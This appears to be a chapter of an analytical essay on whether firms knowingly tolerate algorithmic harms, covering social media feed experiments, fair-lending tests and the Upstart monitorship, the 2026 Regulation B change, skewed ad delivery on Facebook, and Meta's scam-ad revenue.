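Experiments around the 2020 American election tested whether changing people's social media feeds affected their attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources, and the researchers detected no change in political polarisation. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news, but again polarisation didn't measurably change.

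These results count against the simplest claim, that engagement ranking makes individual users more polarised within a few months. They also show that a chronological feed has its own drawbacks, so a company that declines to adopt one isn't necessarily choosing profit over safety. But the experiments could not test what worried Facebook's researchers most, which was that ranking changes what political parties post. The Polish party changed its posts because of how the algorithm ranked posts in everyone's feeds, and changing one voter's feed would not have led it to change them back.

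Roose and colleagues report that after the election Zuckerberg temporarily increased the weight given to the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream sources more visible and highly partisan pages less so. For part of the period, the experiments therefore compared a chronological feed with a comparison group whose Facebook feed was calmer than usual.

A more targeted experiment did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. Moving hostile partisan posts down made participants feel somewhat warmer towards the other party, and moving them up had the opposite effect. Demoting one kind of post is closer to what Facebook's staff had proposed than switching off the algorithm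 is. The effect was modest, and the experiment was too short to show whether it would last.

All four studies concern politics, so they are of little use in assessing the claims about teenagers. The evidence on those claims comes mainly from surveys, internal tests of particular features and the disputed Mercury pilot.

### Verdicts by date

The verdicts below assume that the quoted documents are genuine and fairly described. The last column gives evidence that could change each verdict.

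| Episode | Date | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook adopts MSI | January 2018 | Accident, though possibly a careless one | A forecast before launch that divisive posts would spread |
| Facebook keeps the reshare boost for most subjects | From April 2020 | Tolerated harm | Evidence that the wider fix would have done little good |
| Facebook keeps a positive weight on anger | 2019 to September 2020 | Known harm, but no proof that Facebook kept it for money | A cost estimate used in the 2019 decision |
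| Facebook launches the weaker "bad for the world" demotion | By November 2020 | Partly fixed, with the rest tolerated | Evidence that users valued the posts the stronger version hid |
| Instagram keeps like counts visible by default | From early 2020 | Tolerated harm, on the plaintiffs' account | A fuller record of why Zuckerberg was unconvinced |
| Meta ends Project Mercury | 2020 | Undecided between a reasonable cancellation and willful blindness | Proposals for a better study, and the replies to them |
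| TikTok launches a weak time limit | March 2023 | Tolerated overuse, on Kentucky's account | Evidence that other measures reduced heavy use |
| TikTok limits its fix for repetitive negative feeds | 2022 | Probably tolerated in part | The blacked-out figures for cost and effectiveness |

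## Credit scoring and the refusal of a fairer model

Credit-scoring models can also earn lenders money while burdening some people more than others. A model predicts how likely each applicant is to default (fail to repay), and the lender approves applicants whose predicted risk is low enough. Black applicants may be less likely than white applicants to get a loan, even though nobody at the lender wanted that result. American courts and regulators spent about fifty years developing a test for whether a lender could have avoided such a gap, but the federal consumer bureau dropped the test in 2026.

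### A gap without race in the data

Suppose a lender's model relies mostly on how long applicants have had credit, because people with long credit histories have defaulted less in the past. It approves 90% of applicants with more than ten years of history and 50% of the rest, whatever their race. Of the white applicants, 60% have histories that long, compared with 40% of the Black applicants.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
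|---|---|---|
| Approved with a long history | 60% × 90% = 54% | 40% × 90% = 36% |
| Approved with a short history | 40% × 50% = 20% | 60% × 50% = 30% |
| **All approved** | **74%** | **66%** |

The model does not use race as an input, and applicants with equally long credit histories have the same chance of approval. The gap comes entirely from differences in the length of those histories. Earlier discrimination may have caused these differences, since people whom lenders turned away had less chance to build a record.

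The usual measure of such a gap is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group:

66% ÷ 74% ≈ 0.89

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb for a worrying gap. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) uses a stricter threshold of 0.90 for a gap large enough to matter in practice. The ratio in the example would pass at 0.80 but fail at 0.90.

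The ratio covers only people who apply, so a lender whose advertising rarely reaches Black borrowers could still have a good ratio. The model's training data are also incomplete, because they show whether approved borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have. If an earlier model wrongly rejected many reliable people with short credit histories, the new model has no record of them repaying and may repeat the mistake.

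### What the third step adds

Lawyers say that a rule or model has a disparate impact when it treats everyone by the same criteria but burdens a protected group more. Disparate treatment, by contrast, is intentional discrimination. It includes using race in a model, or using a close proxy for race, which is a variable that predicts default solely or largely because it is correlated with race. A disparate impact isn't automatically illegal. The traditional test has three steps:

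1. Does the model cause a disproportionate adverse impact on a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative, another model that would serve that need about as well with a smaller disparity?

A lender with a large gap can pass the first two steps by showing that its model predicts default. The gap is then lawful unless a fairer alternative exists, in which case the lender can be liable for keeping a harm it could have avoided.

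This is close to asking whether managers turned down a workable fix, except that a plaintiff could win by finding an alternative model the lender never knew about. The disparity might then be a negligent accident, or even a blameless one. Employment law comes closer to requiring a choice. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that one route to liability under the employment statute requires that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative.

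The law has never settled how good the alternative must be. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", while the federal housing department rejected that wording. In an early employment case, *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense did not justify discrimination. Black and colleagues also point to the consumer bureau's actions against the car-finance arms of Honda and Toyota, which let dealers add a markup to customers' interest rates. The bureau named three alternatives, all of which would have cost the lenders interest income. These cases suggest that a lender had to give up something to reduce a disparity, but they leave the amount unclear.

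### Many equally accurate models

The third step matters because fairer models are not always much less accurate. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, which computer scientists call model multiplicity.

Suppose 50 white and 50 Black people apply for loans, and 40 in each group would repay. Two models correctly reject all 20 people who would default, but each also wrongly rejects 20 who would repay:

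| | Reliable white applicants rejected | Reliable Black applicants rejected | Approved (white, Black) | Adverse impact ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 15 | 35, 25 | 0.71 | 80% |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 30, 30 | 1.00 | 80% |

A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model. Choosing Model B removes the gap without making the lender worse off, but another five reliable white applicants are denied loans. Developers can sometimes avoid this tradeoff by making the model more accurate overall.

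Black and colleagues argue that lenders, employers and landlords should therefore have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for fairer models before using one with a disparate impact. Developers already try many combinations of variables and settings to improve accuracy, so measuring disparity as well would take little extra work. Plaintiffs rarely have the data or the money to search for fairer models themselves. Under the proposal, a lender would have to show at the second step that it had searched, and explain why it had stopped. It could no longer defend itself by saying it had never looked.

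*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how much such a search can achieve. It first warns that a plaintiff can almost always find a model that looks better on existing data. At the extreme, a rule could approve exactly the past borrowers who repaid and then approve every later applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but be useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court should compare how models can reasonably be expected to perform on people they have not yet scored. That takes judgment, particularly when one model is much more complex than the other.

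A proper comparison also depends on when the lender had the data. Suppose two models look identical before launch, the lender picks one arbitrarily, and a year of applications shows that the other would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues recommend using only the earlier data to judge whether the lender did something wrong, which guards against hindsight bias, and using all of the data to improve future decisions. But once the lender has the new data, keeping the less fair model becomes a decision.

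Their second question is whether accuracy and equal approval rates conflict mathematically. They can. If 90% of one group would repay and 80% of another, a perfect model approves 90% and 80%, giving a ratio of 0.89 without making a single mistake. But this limit applies only to extremely accurate models. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's usefulness, or utility, as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ reflects how costly bad loans are. A model with no disparity and at least the same utility exists whenever the current model's utility is no higher than

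U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with BR₁ the higher. For two groups of 500 with repayment rates of 90% and 80%, and λ equal to 1, U* is 1 − (500/850 × 0.1), or about 0.94. A model that approves 80% of good borrowers and 30% of bad ones has a utility of 0.5. A lender using that model can't claim that a fairer one is mathematically impossible. But the proof constructs the fairer model using knowledge of who will repay, so it doesn't show that any real lender could build it.

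Finding the least discriminatory model is also computationally hard in general, although Laufer and colleagues prove that an efficient method can come very close if the lender has full information about the population. They tried a much simpler search on two public datasets. They trained thousands of similar models, sampled up to 100 at a time, kept the one with the smallest disparity on one set of people and tested it on another. On a large income dataset, this reduced disparity for every type of model. Utility rose slightly for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but fell for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. On a small German credit dataset, where the disparity was already tiny, the search produced no statistically significant improvement.

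Even when the search worked, it often missed the fairest candidate. With random forests trained on resampled income data, the chosen model was the fairest of the candidates on new people only 37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore regularly reject models that later prove fairer. Black and colleagues say a rejected model might be evidence that the company knew of a better alternative and refused it, but that evidence is strong only if the model already looked fairer, and about as accurate, when the company rejected it.

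### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a financial technology company, gave outsiders unusual access to one of these searches. Since 2014 it has run a platform that uses machine learning and unconventional data, such as education, to assess loan applicants for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. On 1 December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

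Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had, on average, the same graduate income as other colleges.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but that wasn't the main reason they predicted repayment. The method couldn't rule out proxies that the model built by combining variables. Differences in interest rates were below the monitor's threshold. But the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022, which was enough to justify a search for alternatives. The monitor noted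 that gaps of this size are not unusual in credit models and don't by themselves show a violation.

The monitor's team tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and settings and focused on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own confidential error score, which covers early repayment as well as default because both affect what investors earn. The table compares each candidate with Upstart's existing model.

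| Measure | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Misses more defaulters but wrongly flags fewer reliable borrowers |

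Relman Colfax concluded that a court would probably accept Model 2 as a viable alternative, and did not recommend Model 4. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future models instead of adopting Model 2.

The profit estimates probably need the most caution. They assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every loan correctly, so if Model 2 approves someone whom the existing model wrongly rates as risky, the estimate still includes the loss that the existing model predicted. In a separate check on past borrowers, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. This suggests that the alternatives might cost less than estimated, although nobody knows whether the people Upstart rejected would have repaid their loans.

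### How much accuracy is too much to lose?

Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations by the time the monitorship ended in March 2024. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes an impasse over the most important one, on how to decide whether a fairer model is accurate enough.

Both sides began with the same kind of test. Upstart splits its past loans into equal parts, trains a model on all but one part, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this until it has used each part for testing. Here are invented results for an existing model and a fairer alternative:

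| Part left out | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 984 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,020 | 1,025 | 5 |
| **Average** | **1,000** | **1,005** | **5** |

The monitor's method starts with how much the existing model's error varies. In this example, the average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the monitor would expect the average to fall between 993 and 1,007 about 68% of the time. It called this range the Uncertainty Interval. The alternative model's average of 1,005 falls inside the range, so the monitor would treat that model as viable. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this range of performance when it launched the existing model, and could hardly call the same performance inadequate in a fairer one.

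Upstart compares the two models directly. The alternative is worse on every part, by an average of 5 points with a standard error of about 0.3. By this method it is clearly less accurate, and Upstart would reject it.

Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. Both models are tested on the same loans, so anything hard to predict about those loans raises both errors and has little effect on the difference. But the method can't show whether a difference of 5 points matters to anyone. The monitor's method is meant to answer that question, but it does so only indirectly, because the width of the interval depends partly on how much data a lender has. A lender with many more loans would have a narrower interval and might be free to reject the same alternative, even if the loss of accuracy mattered no more to its business.

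For Upstart's real model, the standard error was 10 points, or about 5 using the larger number of tests that Upstart normally runs. Model 2's loss of 4.8 points is within both, but only just within the narrower one. The monitor also trained a fairer model and an ordinary one on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse than the ordinary one on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five parts of the later data. This suggests that small differences measured in development can disappear in use. But the monitor had used some later data to decide which variables to drop, so this was not a clean test.

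Another approach is to check whether a lender is consistent. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders don't rebuild a model until its performance has fallen by 5%, and they would struggle to argue that the same fall is unacceptable in a fairer model. Upstart is fairly consistent by this measure. It typically updates its model for an improvement of as little as one point, so it treats differences smaller than 4.8 points as important even when fairness isn't involved.

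### Upstart's case

Upstart argued that its position differs from a bank's because it depends on money from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy and could take their capital elsewhere if loans performed worse than predicted. The monitor's estimates support part of this argument. Upstart earns a fee for each loan an applicant accepts, so both alternatives would have increased its fees at first, while its partners bore the expected losses. Upstart was therefore not refusing the monitor's standard to protect immediate fee income. Investor pressure is also a structural reason for keeping a disparity, since a rival platform would face the same pressure.

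A broader defence is that a disparity from an accurate model is not the lender's fault. If groups repay at different rates, even a perfect model will approve them at different rates, because of differences in wealth, employment and past discrimination that the lender didn't create. Approving people who are likely to default can also leave them worse off. On this view, a lender should be judged by whether it predicts each group's risk correctly. Upstart tests for this separately, checking whether its model overpredicts default for a protected group.

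This is a good defence when no comparable alternative exists, and the three-step test already allows it. It is much weaker when another model is about as accurate and has a smaller gap, because the lender has some control over the size of the gap, whatever first caused it. A lender also cannot easily show that its model is accurate for people it has always rejected.

The phrase "about as accurate" still needs a definition. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, lenders will rarely or never adopt one, and even elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing". An exact match is unlikely because developers have already tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen measure. Upstart replied that its approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

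Upstart also set two thresholds for its searches. It looks for alternatives whenever a group's ratio is below 0.90, as the monitor recommended. But it planned to use a newer technique, in which a second model detects disparities and helps reduce them, only when the ratio is below 0.80. Between the two thresholds, it would use a more traditional search unless the model was also overpredicting a group's risk. Upstart cited operating costs. If the newer technique works better, as Upstart suggested, the company chose to leave some avoidable disparities in place to save money, although the amounts are unknown.

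Whether Upstart chose to keep a harm therefore depends on what happened after September 2022. Model 2 was already out of date when Upstart refused the monitor's standard, so it was not refusing that model. If its later searches found models with smaller gaps and slightly larger errors, and it turned them down to protect its partners' returns, the avoidable part of the gap was a tolerated harm. If the searches found no such models, Upstart knew about the gap but had no fix to refuse. The public reports don't include the results of those searches or the dollar figures needed to calculate an implied price. The reports exist because Upstart shared its data and methods with the monitor, knowing that some of the findings would become public. Relman Colfax suspected that many companies would not have done so.

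### The 2026 rule: only intent counts

The monitor's analysis relied on a reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that the government has since abandoned. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Act through Regulation B. From 1977 the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The bureau published a rule removing the test on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July.

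The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now says in Regulation B that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't forbid neutral criteria unless they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The National Consumer Law Center quotes the new text in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers.

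Three hypothetical lenders use models that produce the same gap. The first never looked for an alternative, the second found an equally accurate model with a smaller gap and ignored it, and the third chose its variables in order to exclude Black applicants. All three could be liable under the old regulation, but only the third clearly is under the new one. The bureau has raised the grade of fault required for liability to purpose, so knowingly keeping an avoidable gap is no longer enough. The second lender might still face suspicion, because it would have to explain why it preferred the worse model, but inertia would be an innocent explanation under the new rule.

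The bureau mainly argues that the Act's wording covers only intentional discrimination, and that a regulation must follow the statute even if people have relied on the old reading. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a post on a legal blog about the finance industry, praises the rule as a disciplined return to the statute. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, that congressional reports from the time endorsed the effects test, and that Congress amended the Act several times without removing the test. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

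The rule also restricts another way of reducing disparities. During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed a "special purpose credit program" that would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that for-profit lenders may now run such programs only for people who would otherwise get no credit, and no longer for those who would otherwise just pay more for it. These lenders also may not use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

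### The lawsuits and the law that remains

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued the bureau in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, arguing among other things that the change increases the danger from lenders' algorithms. The other plaintiffs are the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), BLDS sells statistical analysis to lenders and others. BLDS also helped monitor Upstart, and the law firm that led the monitorship represents the plaintiffs. They know the subject well, but some of them have a financial interest in lenders continuing to test for disparate impact.

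That interest may help them in court, since plaintiffs must show that the rule harms them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes this requirement as a possible obstacle for the advocacy groups, and notes that a court dismissed an earlier case by the Alliance in 2018 because the group had not shown such harm. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, written arguments will run until 12 January 2027, the loser will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau.

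The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) names their lawyers as the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which had been a party to the Upstart agreement.

Even if both suits fail, borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home or used to improve one. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015 in *Inclusive Communities*. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but NCLC points out that the claims rest on the statute. For personal loans, car loans and credit cards, borrowers may be able to use state law, which is relatively strong in California,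 Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. They can also ask a court to reject the bureau's reading of the federal credit law. The same scoring model could therefore be lawful for a car loan in one state but unlawful for a mortgage there or a car loan in another state.

The industry is challenging state law too. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association sued on 3 September 2026. The association says that the rule makes housing lenders prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas federal law makes the challenger prove that one does. It also says that challengers can rely on general population figures instead of data on a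 lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful.

The association mainly argues that New Jersey discarded limits the Supreme Court set in *Inclusive Communities*, which it says keep disparate impact law from turning into racial balancing. It adds that the safest way to comply with the rule would be to consider race, which federal law forbids in credit decisions. It also claims that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal statutes. Black and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They argue that comparing models' racial effects is different from using race to make a decision about an individual, though they accept that some techniques, such as training a model to equalise approval rates, may raise legal problems. In the earlier example, a lender that switched from Model A to Model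 B would never look at any applicant's race, but it would switch because of the racial pattern in the results, and five reliable white applicants would lose their loans. If courts treat that as racial discrimination, a lender that finds a fairer model could have a legal reason to refuse it, and the refusal would be much weaker evidence that it was putting profit first.

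## Advertising systems that skew delivery or carry fraud

A lender that treats every applicant alike may still have few Black applicants if its ads mostly reach white people. On Facebook and similar platforms, advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, and the platform's software then picks who sees it through auctions that favour cheap clicks. Researchers have found that these auctions can steer job and housing ads away from women or Black users without anyone asking for that. Scammers also buy space through these auctions, and staff at Meta have estimated how much the company earns from them. Carrying fraudulent ads looks much more like a choice than the skewed delivery, which began as an accident.

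### How the auction picks an ad

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes two phases of advertising on a platform. First, the advertiser supplies text and pictures, picks an audience (such as all American adults), and sets a budget or a maximum bid. Then, each time the platform has space to show somebody an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that person. Facebook says the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the bid with predictions of how likely people are to act on the ad and how interesting the person will find it. A low bid can therefore beat a higher one if Facebook expects people to like the ad.

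In a simplified example, total value is the bid for a click multiplied by the chance of a click. A careers website bids 20 cents for a click from anyone. A shoe shop bids 40 cents for a click from a woman and 20 cents for one from a man, because women buy more of its shoes.

| Value in cents | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Careers ad | 20 × 1.7% = 0.34 | 20 × 1.3% = 0.26 |
| Shoe ad | 40 × 1% = 0.40 | 20 × 1% = 0.20 |
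| **Winner** | **Shoe ad** | **Careers ad** |

Anna is more likely than Ben to click on the careers ad, but only Ben sees it. The careers website wanted to reach both of them, and the shoe shop was only trying to sell shoes.

### A science-careers ad that reached more men

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) found this pattern on Facebook. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the same ad in 191 countries and told Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. The website first offered up to 20 cents a click, then raised the limit, to at most 60 cents, in 29 countries where too few people had seen the ad after a week.

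Men saw the ad about 2.53 million times and women 1.98 million times, so men saw it 28% more often. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%. But women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it (0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131% for men), so Facebook can't have learned from these clicks that women weren't interested.

Lambrecht and Tucker didn't randomise who saw the ad, so they had to rule out other explanations. Women used Facebook more actively than men, so there was no shortage of women to show the ad to. The gap was also no larger in countries where women had less education or fewer jobs, which counts against the idea that the algorithm had picked up local prejudice. Price was a better explanation, because separate data showed that women cost more to reach than men, especially at the ages where the gap was most pronounced. Women may have cost more because they were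 more likely than men to buy something after clicking on an ad, as they were in one online retailer's records.

Tucker ran similar ads on other platforms, and Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes some of the results. On Google, men saw the ad 38,000 times and women 29,000 times, at a cost of 19 cents for a man and 20 cents for a woman. On Instagram, it cost 95 cents to reach a man and $1.74 to reach a woman. On Twitter, women saw the ad more often than men, but each view by a woman cost about 17% more.

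For the Facebook test, Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports a price difference of a tiny fraction of a cent per click. The website paid only for clicks in auctions it won, so this figure leaves out the women it lost to higher bidders. Price could therefore still help explain the gap, even though the reported difference seems too small to do so.

Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy of running one campaign for men and another for women, but Facebook automatically rejected the ad because federal law forbids aiming a job ad at only one sex. They suggested that platforms could let advertisers ask for equal delivery to different groups. They also doubted that publishing the algorithm would have warned regulators, who would probably have found only code for keeping advertisers' costs down.

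### How Facebook's predictions skewed delivery

Ali and colleagues tried to separate the effect of price from the effect of Facebook's predictions. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To test price, they ran one ad for the same audience with daily budgets between $1 and $50. The share of men among the people who saw it fell from more than 55% with the smallest budgets to less than 45% with the largest. This supports Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, since an advertiser with little money will lose more of the auctions for expensive users.

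The researchers then kept the budget and target audience fixed and changed the content. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the pictures.

To test whether users caused this by clicking on different ads, the researchers made some pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. The ads were open to all adult users in the United States. Men made up 58% of the audience for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests, compared with 44% for ads with stereotypically female ones. Since users couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

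Race was harder to measure, because Facebook doesn't report it to advertisers. North Carolina's voter records list race, so the researchers built an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. Facebook reports where people see an ad, so the researchers could use the region to infer which group a viewer probably belonged to. About 10% of the views came from outside these regions, and the researchers couldn't classify them.

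The researchers ran ads for eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, and gave them all the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, lumber job ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female, and taxi job ads reached one that was 75% Black. For housing ads, the Black share of the people reached ranged from 51% to over 72%. All the job ads ran at the same time and faced the same competing bids, so competition from other advertisers couldn't explain the differences in who saw them.

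These results describe only the researchers' own ads, which Facebook was asked to optimise for clicks, so they don't show how housing and job ads perform in general. Ali and colleagues also accept that some skew may be harmless. Their ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and their ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white, which could mean that Facebook guessed people's tastes correctly. But a similar guess about who wants a house or a job can keep people from hearing about openings, and may be illegal.

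### The housing settlement

The skew was an accident as long as Facebook's managers didn't know about it. The first public warnings were about a different problem, advertisers' own targeting. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude people from housing ads by "ethnic affinity". To settle several lawsuits, Facebook later stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. This couldn't fix the skew that Ali and colleagues found, because their ads hadn't used any such targeting.

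In 2019 the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in both the targeting and the delivery of ads. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues published their evidence that spring, so Facebook had notice of the problem from then on.

Facebook took three years to agree to a remedy. It chose to have the charge heard in federal court, and the housing department referred the case to the Justice Department, which filed suit and announced a settlement on the same day in June 2022. According to *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The alleged intention was to classify users by characteristics such as race and sex, and to design algorithms that relied on those characteristics. An engineer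 could do that to predict clicks without wanting to keep anyone from finding a home.

Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles Lawsuit over Discrimination in Housing Advertising Tool* (2022). It paid a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed. At its 2020 revenue, the company would take in that amount in less than a minute. The settlement's more demanding terms required Meta to stop using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers and to change how it delivered housing ads.

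Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which reduces the difference between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who see it. If women are 55% of the eligible audience but 42% of the viewers, the gap is 13%, if measured in percentage points. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives the targets for the end of 2023. For the vast majority of housing ads, Meta had to reduce the gap to 10% or less for 91.7% of them by sex and 81.0% by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the results. The targets allowed larger racial gaps in nearly one ad in five, and the settlement didn't require the system for job ads like Lambrecht and Tucker's.

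Meta built the system in roughly six months, so it could perhaps have built something similar soon after the 2019 charge. But the settlement didn't establish whether managers had considered such a fix and rejected it because of the cost. So the skew was a known problem between 2019 and 2022, but it isn't clear that Meta chose to tolerate it.

The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Earlier that year, the housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact rule, so Meta may also face less pressure from regulators than it did in 2022. If Meta now weakened the system, it could hardly call the resulting skew an accident, because it has measured these gaps for years and knows how to reduce them.

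### What Meta knew about scam ads

The predictions that steered ads for lumber jobs towards men also steer scam ads towards people who have clicked on such ads before. A scammer who buys one of these ads is misusing the system, but Meta's responsibility depends on what its managers knew and which remedies they rejected.

Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described a collection of internal Meta documents in articles published in November and December 2025. The articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The reporters chose what to quote, as with the leaked documents about feeds.

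In late 2024 Meta projected that it would earn 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. The figure covers more than fraud, since some of these ads were for illegal casinos or banned medical products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that many of the ads had turned out to be legitimate and that the true figure was lower, but he declined to provide it.

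Another document estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year, or 0.13 cents per view. The estimates show that Meta's staff had measured the problem and thought it was very large, but they don't show how much the company would lose by solving it. If Meta removes the winning ad from an auction, the runner-up gets the space and pays for it. In the earlier example, removing the shoe ad would cost the platform 0.06 cents of value from Anna's visit, not 0.40.

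### The 95% threshold and penalty bids

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. Suppose 1,000 advertisers each have an estimate of 90%. If the estimates are accurate, about 900 are fraudsters and 100 are honest, and Meta bans none of them.

Some caution makes sense, because a mistaken ban can ruin a small business that depends on Facebook. If *p* is the probability of fraud, *F* the harm from leaving a fraudster in business and *H* the harm from banning an honest advertiser, a ban does more good than harm when

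*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

At a threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal if *H* is 19 times *F*. So if the only options were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, Meta was treating one mistaken ban as seriously as 19 missed fraudsters. But it had other options, such as checking an advertiser's identity or holding its ads for review.

In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids", which made advertisers pay more to win an auction if they looked like fraudsters but fell below the threshold for a ban. Suppose Meta counts only half of a suspect's bid. A suspect who offers $10 would lose to an honest advertiser who offers $6, and would have to offer more than $12 to win. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one.

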